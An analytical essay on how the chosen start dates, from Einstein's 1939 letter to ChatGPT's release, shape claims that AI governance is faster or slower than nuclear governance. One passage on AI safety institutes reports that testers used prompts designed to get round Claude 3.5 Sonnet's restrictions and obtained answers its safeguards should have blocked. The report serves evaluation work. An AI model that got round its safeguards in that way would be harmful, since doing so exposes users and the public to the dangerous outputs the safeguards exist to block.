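# Choosing the start date when comparing the speed of AI and nuclear governance

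## What the speed comparison measures

People who write about AI policy often ask whether governments moved faster to control nuclear technology or artificial intelligence (AI). The answer depends on the start date chosen for each, and both histories offer several reasonable ones. Governments control dangerous technologies through laws, treaties and public bodies. For nuclear technology, these include the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and the 1960s treaties against weapons tests and the spread of weapons. For AI, they include the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first of these institutes in November 2023.

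Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, counted from Hiroshima and Nagasaki when he told a conference in Washington on 28 November 2023, "It took 18 years to get to a treaty over test bans" (Axios, 2023). He added, "We don't have that kind of time today." His count is right, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, one day short of 18 years after Hiroshima. But scientists had warned President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb in a letter dated August 1939, and the treaty came 24 years after that letter.

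Schmidt gave no start date for AI. Instead, he compared the 18 years with a deadline, saying that AI capabilities that could endanger humanity might arrive within five to ten years. Smith (2022) reported in the *Independent* that Schmidt had already called AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2022. That was four months before the release of ChatGPT, so the release is not a clear start date for his comparison, although it came two days short of a year before he spoke. A listener who concludes from his remark that AI governance is faster or slower than nuclear governance has to choose a start date for AI.

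### Hope and warning from the same history

The nuclear comparison is "now ubiquitous" in government rhetoric and policy debate, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, and people draw opposite lessons from it, one of them hopeful. Karryl Kim Sagun-Trajano argued in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, that AI regulation, if done right, need not repeat a nuclear track "that spanned decades". Events in late 2023 gave this hope some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) listed several from around the time of that autumn's AI safety summit in Britain: a White House order that required certain companies to disclose training runs and test results, a draft code of conduct from the G7 and a new United Nations panel of experts. The hopeful reasoning is that if governments can build institutions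 this quickly, the danger is manageable. Neither text compares the founding of the AI safety institutes with that of the IAEA, but a reader can easily do so, and AI governance looks fast when the institutes came less than a year after ChatGPT and the IAEA came twelve years after Hiroshima.

Other hopeful writers treat the nuclear record as a success and give little weight to how long it took. Miotti's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* begins its account with the first atomic test on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima.

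The other lesson is a warning that governance can take a long time. According to *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, in Homeland Security Newswire, international cooperation on non-proliferation became possible "only many years after" the failed American plan of 1946 for international control. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, counts from the end of the Second World War and finds that the first international nuclear authority took over a decade to build. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she also cautions against simple analogies between the two technologies. A Financial Times opinion piece, *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, includes both lessons. Its subtitle warns that stability can take decades, and its first paragraph recalls with admiration that the US government proposed UN control of nuclear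 resources less than a year after Hiroshima.

The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima and eighteen years after the 1939 letter, so neither interval amounts to "decades." The count from Hiroshima exceeds two decades only if it ends at something later, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Writers who agree on the start date can therefore still disagree about how long nuclear governance took, because they choose different end dates.

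### Start events, finish events and intervals

A start event is the dated event from which someone counts, and a finish event is the dated founding, law or treaty at which the count stops. The interval is the calendar time between them. Schmidt's start event was the atomic bombing of Japan and his finish event was the test-ban treaty, which gives an interval of 18 years.

An interval in this sense does not measure how far the technology moved in the meantime, which is what many complaints about slow AI governance are about. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) says AI systems are gaining capabilities and autonomy faster than the institutions meant to govern them can respond. A law could arrive within a year and still be late by that standard. Antena 3's *Legea AI a UE, depășită după doar doi ani* reports that The New York Times, drawing on more than 20 interviews,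 described the gap between AI and policymaking as one of the largest in history. That judgement is about relative pace, so no choice of start date can confirm or refute it. An interval also does not measure the amount of governance. Orlando Sentinel's *Out Of Control* (2026) complains that "we are doing less to govern" AI than people once did for the nuclear menace, which could be true even if every AI institution had arrived early.

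How impressive a short interval is depends on what was in place at the end of it, so the finish events need explaining too. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors work inside the facilities that handle the material, and Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, stresses that this gives the agency a standing technical presence in countries that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) credits the agency with discovering several violations and helping to reverse most of them, but counts Iraq in the late 1980s and North Korea as failures. The agency's short-lived forerunner, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), was created in January 1946, but its members never agreed on a plan for international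 control.

An AI safety institute, by contrast, is a national body whose technical staff examine advanced models, often before release, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In November 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested the biological, cyber and software capabilities of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers tried prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions and, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, obtained answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The institutes concentrate on evaluation rather than enforcement, as All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* explains, and Accascina notes that the British and American ones test models under voluntary agreements with the developers. These two have since been renamed the AI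 Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Five other jurisdictions had set up similar bodies by the time IAPS published *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*.

The claim that AI safety institutes came faster than the IAEA compares a national testing laboratory, which a government can set up by announcement, with an international inspectorate that needed a statute and the consent of dozens of states. The simpler body would be expected to come sooner. Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that a real AI counterpart to the IAEA would know where the world's largest data centres are and be able to inspect them. The US Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, is a closer match to the institutes in that a single government could adopt it alone, but a worse match in that it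 gave a civilian commission legal authority over nuclear development. No AI safety institute has comparable powers.

### Seven places to begin

Scholars already begin the nuclear story at different points. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Some concentrate on the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945; one prominent study dwells on the proposals for international control made between 1944 and 1951. Three nuclear events are the usual candidates for a start event, and four events in AI:

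- On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilárd, to warn Roosevelt that uranium might make a bomb possible.
- On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor to sustain a nuclear chain reaction.
- On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and the world learned that such weapons existed.
- In the autumn of 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, won a leading research contest by a wide margin and turned the field towards deep learning.
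- In May 2020 the company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many written tasks after seeing only a few examples.
- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gained a million users in days and 100 million in months, as Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, recount.
- On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that did well on professional and academic examinations.

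Pairing each nuclear start event with each AI start event gives twelve pairings (three times four). The events differed greatly in what they did and whom they reached. Einstein's letter reached a president and hardly anyone else, while ChatGPT reached the public directly. The Chicago reactor was a secret demonstration, whereas AlexNet was a public one that few people outside computer science noticed.

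### The ratio

For any pairing, one number expresses the comparison:

ratio = (AI finish − AI start) ÷ (nuclear finish − nuclear start)

The ratio is the length of the AI interval divided by the length of the nuclear one, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the AI interval was half as long. AI governance looks faster when the ratio is below 1, and nuclear governance looks faster when it is above 1.

If the nuclear finish event is the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear governance took 360 days counted from Hiroshima, or 2,556 days (one day short of seven years) counted from the Einstein–Szilárd letter. The same law looks like a prompt response to a new weapon on the first count and a slow response to an old warning on the second.

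Britain announced its AI safety institute on 2 November 2023, 337 days after ChatGPT's release. Dividing that interval by the 360 days from Hiroshima to the Act gives a ratio of 0.94, so AI governance looks very slightly faster than nuclear governance. Dividing it by the longer nuclear count of 2,556 days gives 0.13, which makes AI governance look more than seven times as fast. If the AI count starts with AlexNet instead, the institute took eleven years and the ratio against Hiroshima rises to about 11, so AI governance looks much slower even though the finish events are the same. When the nuclear count starts at Hiroshima, AI governance looks slower for any AI start event before 7 November 2022, which is only 23 days before ChatGPT's release.

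An earlier nuclear start date lowers the ratio by lengthening the period in the denominator, while an earlier AI start date raises it by lengthening the period in the numerator. Someone could therefore make AI governance look fast by counting from Einstein's letter and GPT-4, or slow by counting from Hiroshima and AlexNet, without getting any date wrong.

The effect of the start date depends on the finish event. Starting from the letter rather than from Hiroshima adds 2,196 days to every nuclear interval. This makes the interval to the Atomic Energy Act seven times as long, but the interval to the IAEA, whose statute came into force nearly twelve years after Hiroshima, only one and a half times as long. The earlier an institution was created, the larger the proportional effect of the start date. Nearly all AI institutions are early in this sense, because the ten and a half years between AlexNet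 and GPT-4 are far longer than the time from GPT-4 to the first safety institute. A fair test of start dates also has to hold the finish events fixed, so that any difference in the result can be attributed to the start date.

Some intervals are still open, meaning that their minimum length is known but their final length is not. One is the interval from ChatGPT to an AI counterpart of the IAEA. In July 2026 Accascina could find no multilateral body with technical staff able to examine an AI laboratory's work. At the UN General Assembly that September, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, more than 30 countries were still urging others to explore whether the world needs a new AI institution. By early October 2026 the interval had reached three years and ten months, or about 0.32 of the time from Hiroshima to the IAEA. That figure does not mean that AI is ahead, because the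 ratio grows every day until such a body exists. An open interval cannot show that AI governance has been faster, only that it has been slower. With these two start events, the ratio will reach 1 on 22 November 2034 if governments have not founded such a body by then.

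## Starting from 1939 or 1942, before the bomb existed

A timeline of nuclear governance can start years before Hiroshima, with the Einstein–Szilárd letter of August 1939 or the Chicago reactor of December 1942. Only physicists and a few officials knew then that a bomb might be possible. Anyone who starts from either event assumes that governments already knew enough to act, and so has to ask what governments knew and what they could have done about it during a war.

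Two earlier start dates are possible. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) traces the idea behind the weapon to 1933, when Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in Britain, imagined a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron would strike an atom, which would release more than one neutron, and each of these would strike another atom. Szilárd saw the military use very quickly. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. But he knew of no atom that behaved this way. In a 2014 interview with Katja Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said that nobody in 1934 had good reason to think the idea workable. Szilárd wanted to begin his search for a suitable atom with iridium, which is fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table.

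Leó Szilárd's 1933 idea of a chain reaction lacked a suitable reaction until December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. After the news became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised within about a week that a chain reaction might follow. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 came about 7.6 years after Hahn's discovery and nearly 13 years after Szilárd's idea. Neither date is a good start for a governance interval, because there was nothing to govern in 1933 and nobody had yet told a government in December 1938 that there might be.

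### What Einstein asked Roosevelt for

The Library of Congress's *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020) says the letter was drafted over about four weeks, between 18 July and 15 August 1939. It says the letter came about because Szilárd and two other Hungarian-born physicists, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, wanted to keep Germany away from the uranium mines of the Belgian Congo. They went to Einstein because he knew the Queen of Belgium.

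The letter they settled on went to the American president instead. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt that new work by Fermi and Szilárd might soon turn uranium into an important source of energy, and that this called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He was more confident about the chain reaction than about a bomb, which he called "conceivable -- though much less certain" in a passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reprinted on the letter's anniversary. He thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, so he pictured it arriving by boat and destroying a port. Such a heavy bomb fits the estimates of the day. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin had published a calculation that a bare sphere of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily, would need to weigh 44 tons to sustain a chain reaction.

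Einstein warned the president that Germany might build a bomb. He asked him to choose someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, to secure a supply of uranium ore for the United States and to speed up the experiments, which university budgets were holding back. Einstein suggested that private donors might provide the money and industrial laboratories the equipment. He closed with the news that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He did not ask for a treaty, inspections or any limit on the weapon.

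According to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, the economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter in person on 11 October 1939, 70 days after the date on it. The outbreak of war had delayed him. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* describes Roosevelt as noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, then convinced over breakfast the next morning. He wrote back to Einstein on 19 October to say that he had set up a committee. The department also says that Roosevelt took over two months to see Sachs "after receiving Einstein's letter", which cannot be right if Sachs brought it. Someone who thinks the clock should start when a government hears a warning, rather than when a scientist signs one, would start it on 11 October.

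The Advisory Committee on Uranium first met on 21 October 1939, ten days after Sachs saw the president. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history better known as the Smyth Report, lists its three members as Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, and two ordnance officers, one from the Army and one from the Navy. The committee's report of 1 November mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb, and recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for measurements. The first funding, $6,000, came early in 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

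Wellerstein disputes the claim, common in official accounts, that the letter was the origin of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the bomb. He told Grace that the committee existed only to pay for experiments, that some other part of the government would soon have set up a similar one, and that the turning point came from Britain. In 1941 a British committee concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. Briggs filed its report away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, travelled to the United States to find out what had happened to the report and persuaded influential American scientists to push for a much larger effort. Ord gives the same account, and his figures support it: spending was $15 million in the three years before the autumn of 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after.

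This dispute doesn't affect the choice of start date if the count is meant to begin when a government knew of the danger. Roosevelt certainly knew by October 1939, whether or not that knowledge led to the bomb. (Fermi had met Navy representatives that March, and they said they were interested and asked him to keep them informed.) The letter's main weakness as a start date is that it had nothing to do with control. Einstein asked for support for research, and he got a modest version of it within three months of the date on his letter. Nobody had asked Roosevelt to control the bomb, so it would be unfair to him to count the next seven years as a delay in governing it.

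### What the Chicago reactor proved

The United States had already decided to build the bomb when the first reactor worked in December 1942. Ord dates the full commitment to September of that year, when Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge and the project received a top priority rating. According to an account on Atomic Archive, the reactor's success was "one more piece for the jigsaw puzzle" and reassured the leaders of a project that had already moved ahead on many fronts. A start date of December 1942 therefore marks a scientific result rather than a government decision.

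Fermi's team built the reactor in a disused squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. The reactor was a pile of graphite bricks, many with lumps of uranium inside. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium atoms, and cadmium rods absorbed neutrons to hold the reaction back. Fermi wanted to know k, the average number of new fissions that each fission leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1. With the last rod partly withdrawn, k reached 1.0006, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, meaning each generation of fissions was 0.06 per cent larger than the one before. The reactor ran for 28 minutes and produced about half a watt.

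This showed that ordinary uranium, without costly enrichment, could sustain a chain reaction, and that people could start, hold and stop it. The German programme never achieved this. The result also mattered for weapons, because a reactor turns part of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The National Park Service traces the development of reactors from Chicago to a larger experimental one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and then to the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

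Much about the bomb was still unproven in December 1942. A bomb has to work with fast neutrons in nearly pure material, because a reaction that relies on slow ones heats the uranium and blows it apart before much of it has split. Nobody had yet collected enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a weapon. The Oak Ridge plants, which mainly separated uranium-235, later took about 60 per cent of the whole budget. Plutonium needed a new and very difficult design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal inwards from all sides. Even the step from Fermi's reactor to the production reactors at Hanford was large. Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* explains that the Hanford reactors needed a cooling system to carry off enormous heat, while Fermi's had none. The first bomb test came more than two and a half years after the Chicago experiment.

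Very few people knew about the experiment. A few dozen watched in the squash court, including Szilárd, Wigner and an engineer from the chemical company DuPont, according to the Nuclear Museum. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, telephoned James Conant, one of the government's senior science administrators, and told him in an improvised code that "the Italian navigator has landed in the New World". The public remained largely unaware of the experiment until after the war, according to EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction*.

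Because of the same secrecy, the experimenters also regulated themselves. The reactor had no radiation shielding and stood in one of the most densely populated parts of the country. Fermi persuaded Compton that his calculations ruled out an explosion. One scientist stood by with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held up an emergency control rod, and others waited with a cadmium solution to flood the pile. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that later took over the programme, still called the experiment a gamble. Szilárd later wrote that he had told Fermi on the balcony that the day would go down as a black one for mankind. His recollection is weaker evidence of what people foresaw in 1942 than anything they wrote at the time.

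### Agreements and appeals made in secret

Some governance existed before the bomb did. On 19 August 1943, at a conference in Quebec, Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement on developing the weapon together. Each country promised never to use it against the other, to use it against anyone else only if both consented, and to share no information with third parties unless both agreed. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the arrangement from Washington. The two countries followed the consent rule in July 1945, when Britain used this committee to consent to the use of the bomb against Japan.

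The Quebec Agreement, the first international nuclear agreement, was therefore signed nearly two years before the first bomb existed. If it is the finish event, counting from Hiroshima gives a negative interval, which is perhaps the best single argument for an earlier start date. The agreement came 260 days after the Chicago reactor started up and just over four years after the 1939 letter.

Whether the agreement should count as governance is less clear. Roosevelt and Churchill were managing a partnership to make the bomb, and they set no limit on the number of weapons and provided for no inspections. They also kept the agreement secret from the Soviet Union, their ally, and Churchill made the text public only in 1954. It was at best a very fragile institution, since Congress undid it without knowing it existed when it passed the 1946 Act, which cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain.

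The two governments also tried to control the supply of uranium ore. By the end of the war they held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, according to Ord. He doubts that this could have lasted, because lower-grade ore is too common for anyone to control.

Proposals for wider control came from inside the project. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued to Roosevelt and Churchill that the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to prevent an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt but that Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. This overstates Roosevelt's support. In September 1944 he and Churchill initialled a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, that rejected telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Ord thinks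 there was little to lose by Bohr's plan, because Soviet spies already had much of the information, but he is unsure whether it would have done much to avert the Cold War.

Two months later a committee of project scientists under Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist at General Electric, delivered a report to Compton on the future of nuclear research. The Jeffries Report, which Fermi helped to write, warned that the United States could not count on keeping its lead and called for an international administration with police powers over nuclear weapons. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, reached a similar view. Wellerstein told Grace that during the war Bush lobbied Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, very hard for international control to be in place before any other country had the bomb.

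In June 1945 James Franck and six colleagues in Chicago, including Szilárd, went further and opposed a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report called for a demonstration first, partly because its signatories thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust that any later agreement would need. Four senior scientists who advised the government on the bomb's use, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, rejected the report, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. In July Szilárd and 69 others signed a petition, which President Truman never saw, asking him to give Japan a chance to surrender on known terms and to consider the risk of an arms race.

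Hatz places Bohr's appeals first in a series of control proposals that continues through the American plan of 1946. If the count should begin when somebody first asked a head of government for controls on the weapon, it begins with Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944, only about 2.2 years before the 1946 Act.

### What people foresaw, and what secrecy ruled out

The case for an early start date depends on people having foreseen the bomb. In a study published in 2015 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, Grace examined the best-known example, asking whether Szilárd had predicted a dangerous technology years ahead and acted to reduce the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which lists her conclusions and cautions that nobody had separately vetted them, supports the claim about his prediction better than the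 claim about his actions. Szilárd was right that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb built on it would be thousands of times stronger than any then in use, and that such weapons might matter in the conflict with Germany. His secret patent did not keep the idea from others or interest the military. His warning to Roosevelt led to the uranium committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

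Szilárd had more success in persuading physicists to withhold their results. Leading American and British scientists agreed in the spring of 1939, but Joliot-Curie refused and published his measurement of the neutrons that fission releases. Grace blames that paper for prompting several powers to begin weapons programmes. She thinks Szilárd's efforts overall probably slowed the German project, though this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. According to Ord, Szilárd also persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly, and without Fermi's paper they probably remained dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had significant foresight and tried very hard, but did not obviously do good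 overall.

Their foresight was also not widely shared. Fermi, who later built the reactor, thought in 1939 that a fission bomb was too speculative to worry much about. Bohr said that year that nobody could make one without turning the United States into a huge factory. By 1941, according to Wellerstein, the American view was that reactors were probably feasible but a bomb would take more effort than it was worth in wartime. An official who did nothing about control in those years was following respectable scientific advice. We now single out the 1939 letter because its warning came true, and choosing a start date by hindsight makes governments look slower than they were.

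Secrecy is the more serious objection to these start dates. A public institution needs a law, a budget and a legislature that knows what it is voting for. In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt restricted discussion of nuclear policy to six people. According to the Smyth Report, they were Roosevelt himself, the vice-president, the Secretary of War, the Army's Chief of Staff, Bush and Conant. Bush told the project's scientists to keep out of policy, which Ord considers a large mistake. Truman became vice-president in January 1945 but learned what the project was for only after Roosevelt died in April. Although the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, nobody could have publicly proposed an agency to oversee it, let alone an international one.

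This objection applies more strongly to 1942 than to 1939. In 1939 the physics was still public. Joliot-Curie's group published in *Nature* that spring, and on 29 April the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions. American journals began to screen papers on uranium only in the spring of 1940, and the Army imposed full military secrecy later still. A public debate about controlling the technology was therefore possible for some months after Einstein signed his letter, although hardly anyone would have seen the need for it. By December 1942, secrecy had made such a debate impossible.

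One can reply that governments chose secrecy and should answer for its consequences. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reprints an abstract in which Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the early attempts at international control, conclude that secrecy is likely to play an "important, and perhaps harmful, role". According to Hatz, they reason that secrecy damages deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. Secrecy also failed to keep out the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most after the war. For much of the war, Soviet agents knew more about the bomb than Congress did. Soviet intelligence had a summary of the British bomb report in September 1941, about as soon as American scientists did, and Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

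The reply works if the question is how long people lived with a foreseeable danger, because the wartime years count toward that total whoever chose the secrecy. But the comparison with AI is usually about how quickly public institutions respond to a danger, and no parliament or international body could respond to something its members had never heard of. Most of the time between these early dates and the 1946 Act is therefore of little use for that comparison.

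The Atomic Energy Act came 7.0 years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was written, or 6.8 years after Sachs took it to the president. It came 3.7 years (1,338 days) after the Chicago reactor first ran. The public did not know that the bomb existed for the first 86 per cent of the time between the letter and the Act, or for the first 73 per cent of the time between the reactor and the Act.

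## Starting from Hiroshima

People who time the growth of nuclear governance usually start on 6 August 1945, because the bomb stopped being a secret that day. On 12 August the US government published the Smyth Report, its official history of the Manhattan Project. In October Congress was considering an atomic energy bill. By December a Senate committee was hearing physicists such as Alvin Weinberg, whose testimony RSIS treats as the original call for nuclear regulation, although Bohr and others had already called for it in secret.

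The harm was just as public. In *History of the IAEA*, Fischer, a former official of the agency, puts the deaths in Hiroshima at 140,000 by the end of 1945. Anyone who read a newspaper after Hiroshima could judge the danger, whereas Roosevelt had to take a physicist's word for it in 1939. Fischer also points out that all but perhaps a select few of the diplomats who signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945 knew nothing of the bomb. Seven months later, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, which was about atomic energy.

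A count could also start 21 days before Hiroshima, with Trinity, the first atomic test, held in the New Mexico desert. President Eisenhower began his account of the atomic age with Trinity in a 1953 speech reprinted in *Atoms for Peace*. But the Army kept the test secret, so it has the same weakness as the Chicago reactor. The earlier start would also make little difference, adding 6 per cent to the time from Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act and half of one per cent to the time to the IAEA.

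### The first seventeen months

Governments moved quickly at first. On 15 November 1945, 101 days after Hiroshima, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration in Washington (Truman Library, 1945). They conceded that no single nation could have a monopoly of the weapon. They asked for a UN commission to propose ways to share basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and protect complying states through inspection and other means. They would not share industrial know-how until enforceable safeguards were devised.

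The Soviet Union agreed to the commission, the UNAEC, at a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow on 27 December. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946, 171 days after Hiroshima. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946) records that 47 of the 51 members voted in favour and none against. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand quotes the Soviet delegate, who welcomed the vote as the first important act of the members' joint efforts for peace.

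The UN General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, two weeks after the Assembly first met, so it could hardly have acted sooner. But the commission could only study and recommend. At the Moscow conference in December 1945, the Soviet Union had also insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto, and the Americans and British had accepted this.

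The United States then had to decide what to propose to the commission. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. A group of consultants led by Oppenheimer did most of the work and finished in March. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that inspectors could not stop a country from cheating if it ran its own uranium mines and plants. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the mines and run every activity with a military use, while national governments ran ordinary power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and its bombs last.

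Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. On 14 June 1946, at the UNAEC's opening session, Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted by the Carnegie Endowment). He had kept much of the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme but made it harder for Moscow to accept. No country could use its veto to escape punishment, which might include atomic attack. Private companies would keep the mining and refining. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

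Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty with the steps in the opposite order. The veto would stay, and all countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty coming into force, though only the United States had any.

Congress, which needed nobody else's consent, reached a result sooner. The military backed the bill of October 1945, and a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon in December led to a fight over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. Truman signed McMahon's version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947, 513 days after Hiroshima. Counting to that date instead of the signing makes the interval 43 per cent longer.

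Passing the Act quickly had some drawbacks. Fischer describes it as a dyke that Congress built hastily around American nuclear technology, and it was leaking by 1953. Nine months before signing the Act, Truman had signed a declaration that no nation could keep a monopoly. The Act also took up the scientists' time. A historian quoted in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that in 1946 they put far more energy into winning civilian control at home than into examining the American plan for international control.

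### How long radical control was discussable

Zaidi and Dafoe find it "amazing" that the debate on international control got as far as it did in 1946. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted serious proposals of this kind, and the UN Charter placed much lighter obligations on its members than these proposals would have. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why officials listened. Many people expected that any future major war would destroy cities and kill millions. A terrible war had just ended, and ordinary politics seemed to have failed. Governments were already building new international bodies, including the UN itself. The atomic scientists also used their sudden fame to campaign.

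Hiroshima explains only the atomic scientists' fame and most of the fear about a future war. The war's end would have left governments exhausted and busy with new institutions even without the bombing. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, so a count from August 1945 cannot separate the effects of the two events. It measures how fast governments respond to the end of a world war as well as to a frightening technology.

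In September 1945 Stimson, the Secretary of War, urged Truman to approach Moscow directly about controlling the bomb. In February 1946 the discovery of Soviet atomic spies turned many Americans against cooperation, and the diplomat George Kennan sent a long telegram from Moscow arguing against trying it. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. By this timeline, the American government took international control seriously for less than a year, and Baruch spoke near the end of that period.

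Sources disagree about how sincere Baruch was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* introduces his proposal as an early and serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians now doubt he was more than weakly committed to it, and that one thinks he designed it as propaganda from the start. They also report that historians believe the Soviet Union never expected anyone to accept Gromyko's plan.

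Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. One was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Another was inspection, because Moscow would have seen any inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington as a threat to its survival. Stalin had in any case committed fully to building a bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. If he was right, Moscow was never open to international control, though Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side.

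In December 1946, ten of the UNAEC's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the other delegates understood this as a veto.

### Deadlock, then a different kind of agency

The UNAEC decided in 1948 that its work was no longer meaningful, and a 2026 forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, dates its dissolution to 1952. Meanwhile, the United States and the Soviet Union kept working on their bombs. Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. It tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The United States responded by building a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952.

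In January 1953 a panel of State Department consultants urged the government to be more candid with the public about nuclear weapons, according to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021). Stalin died in March, the fighting in Korea stopped in July, and in August the Soviet Union announced its own hydrogen bomb. On 8 December Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly in his "Atoms for Peace" speech.

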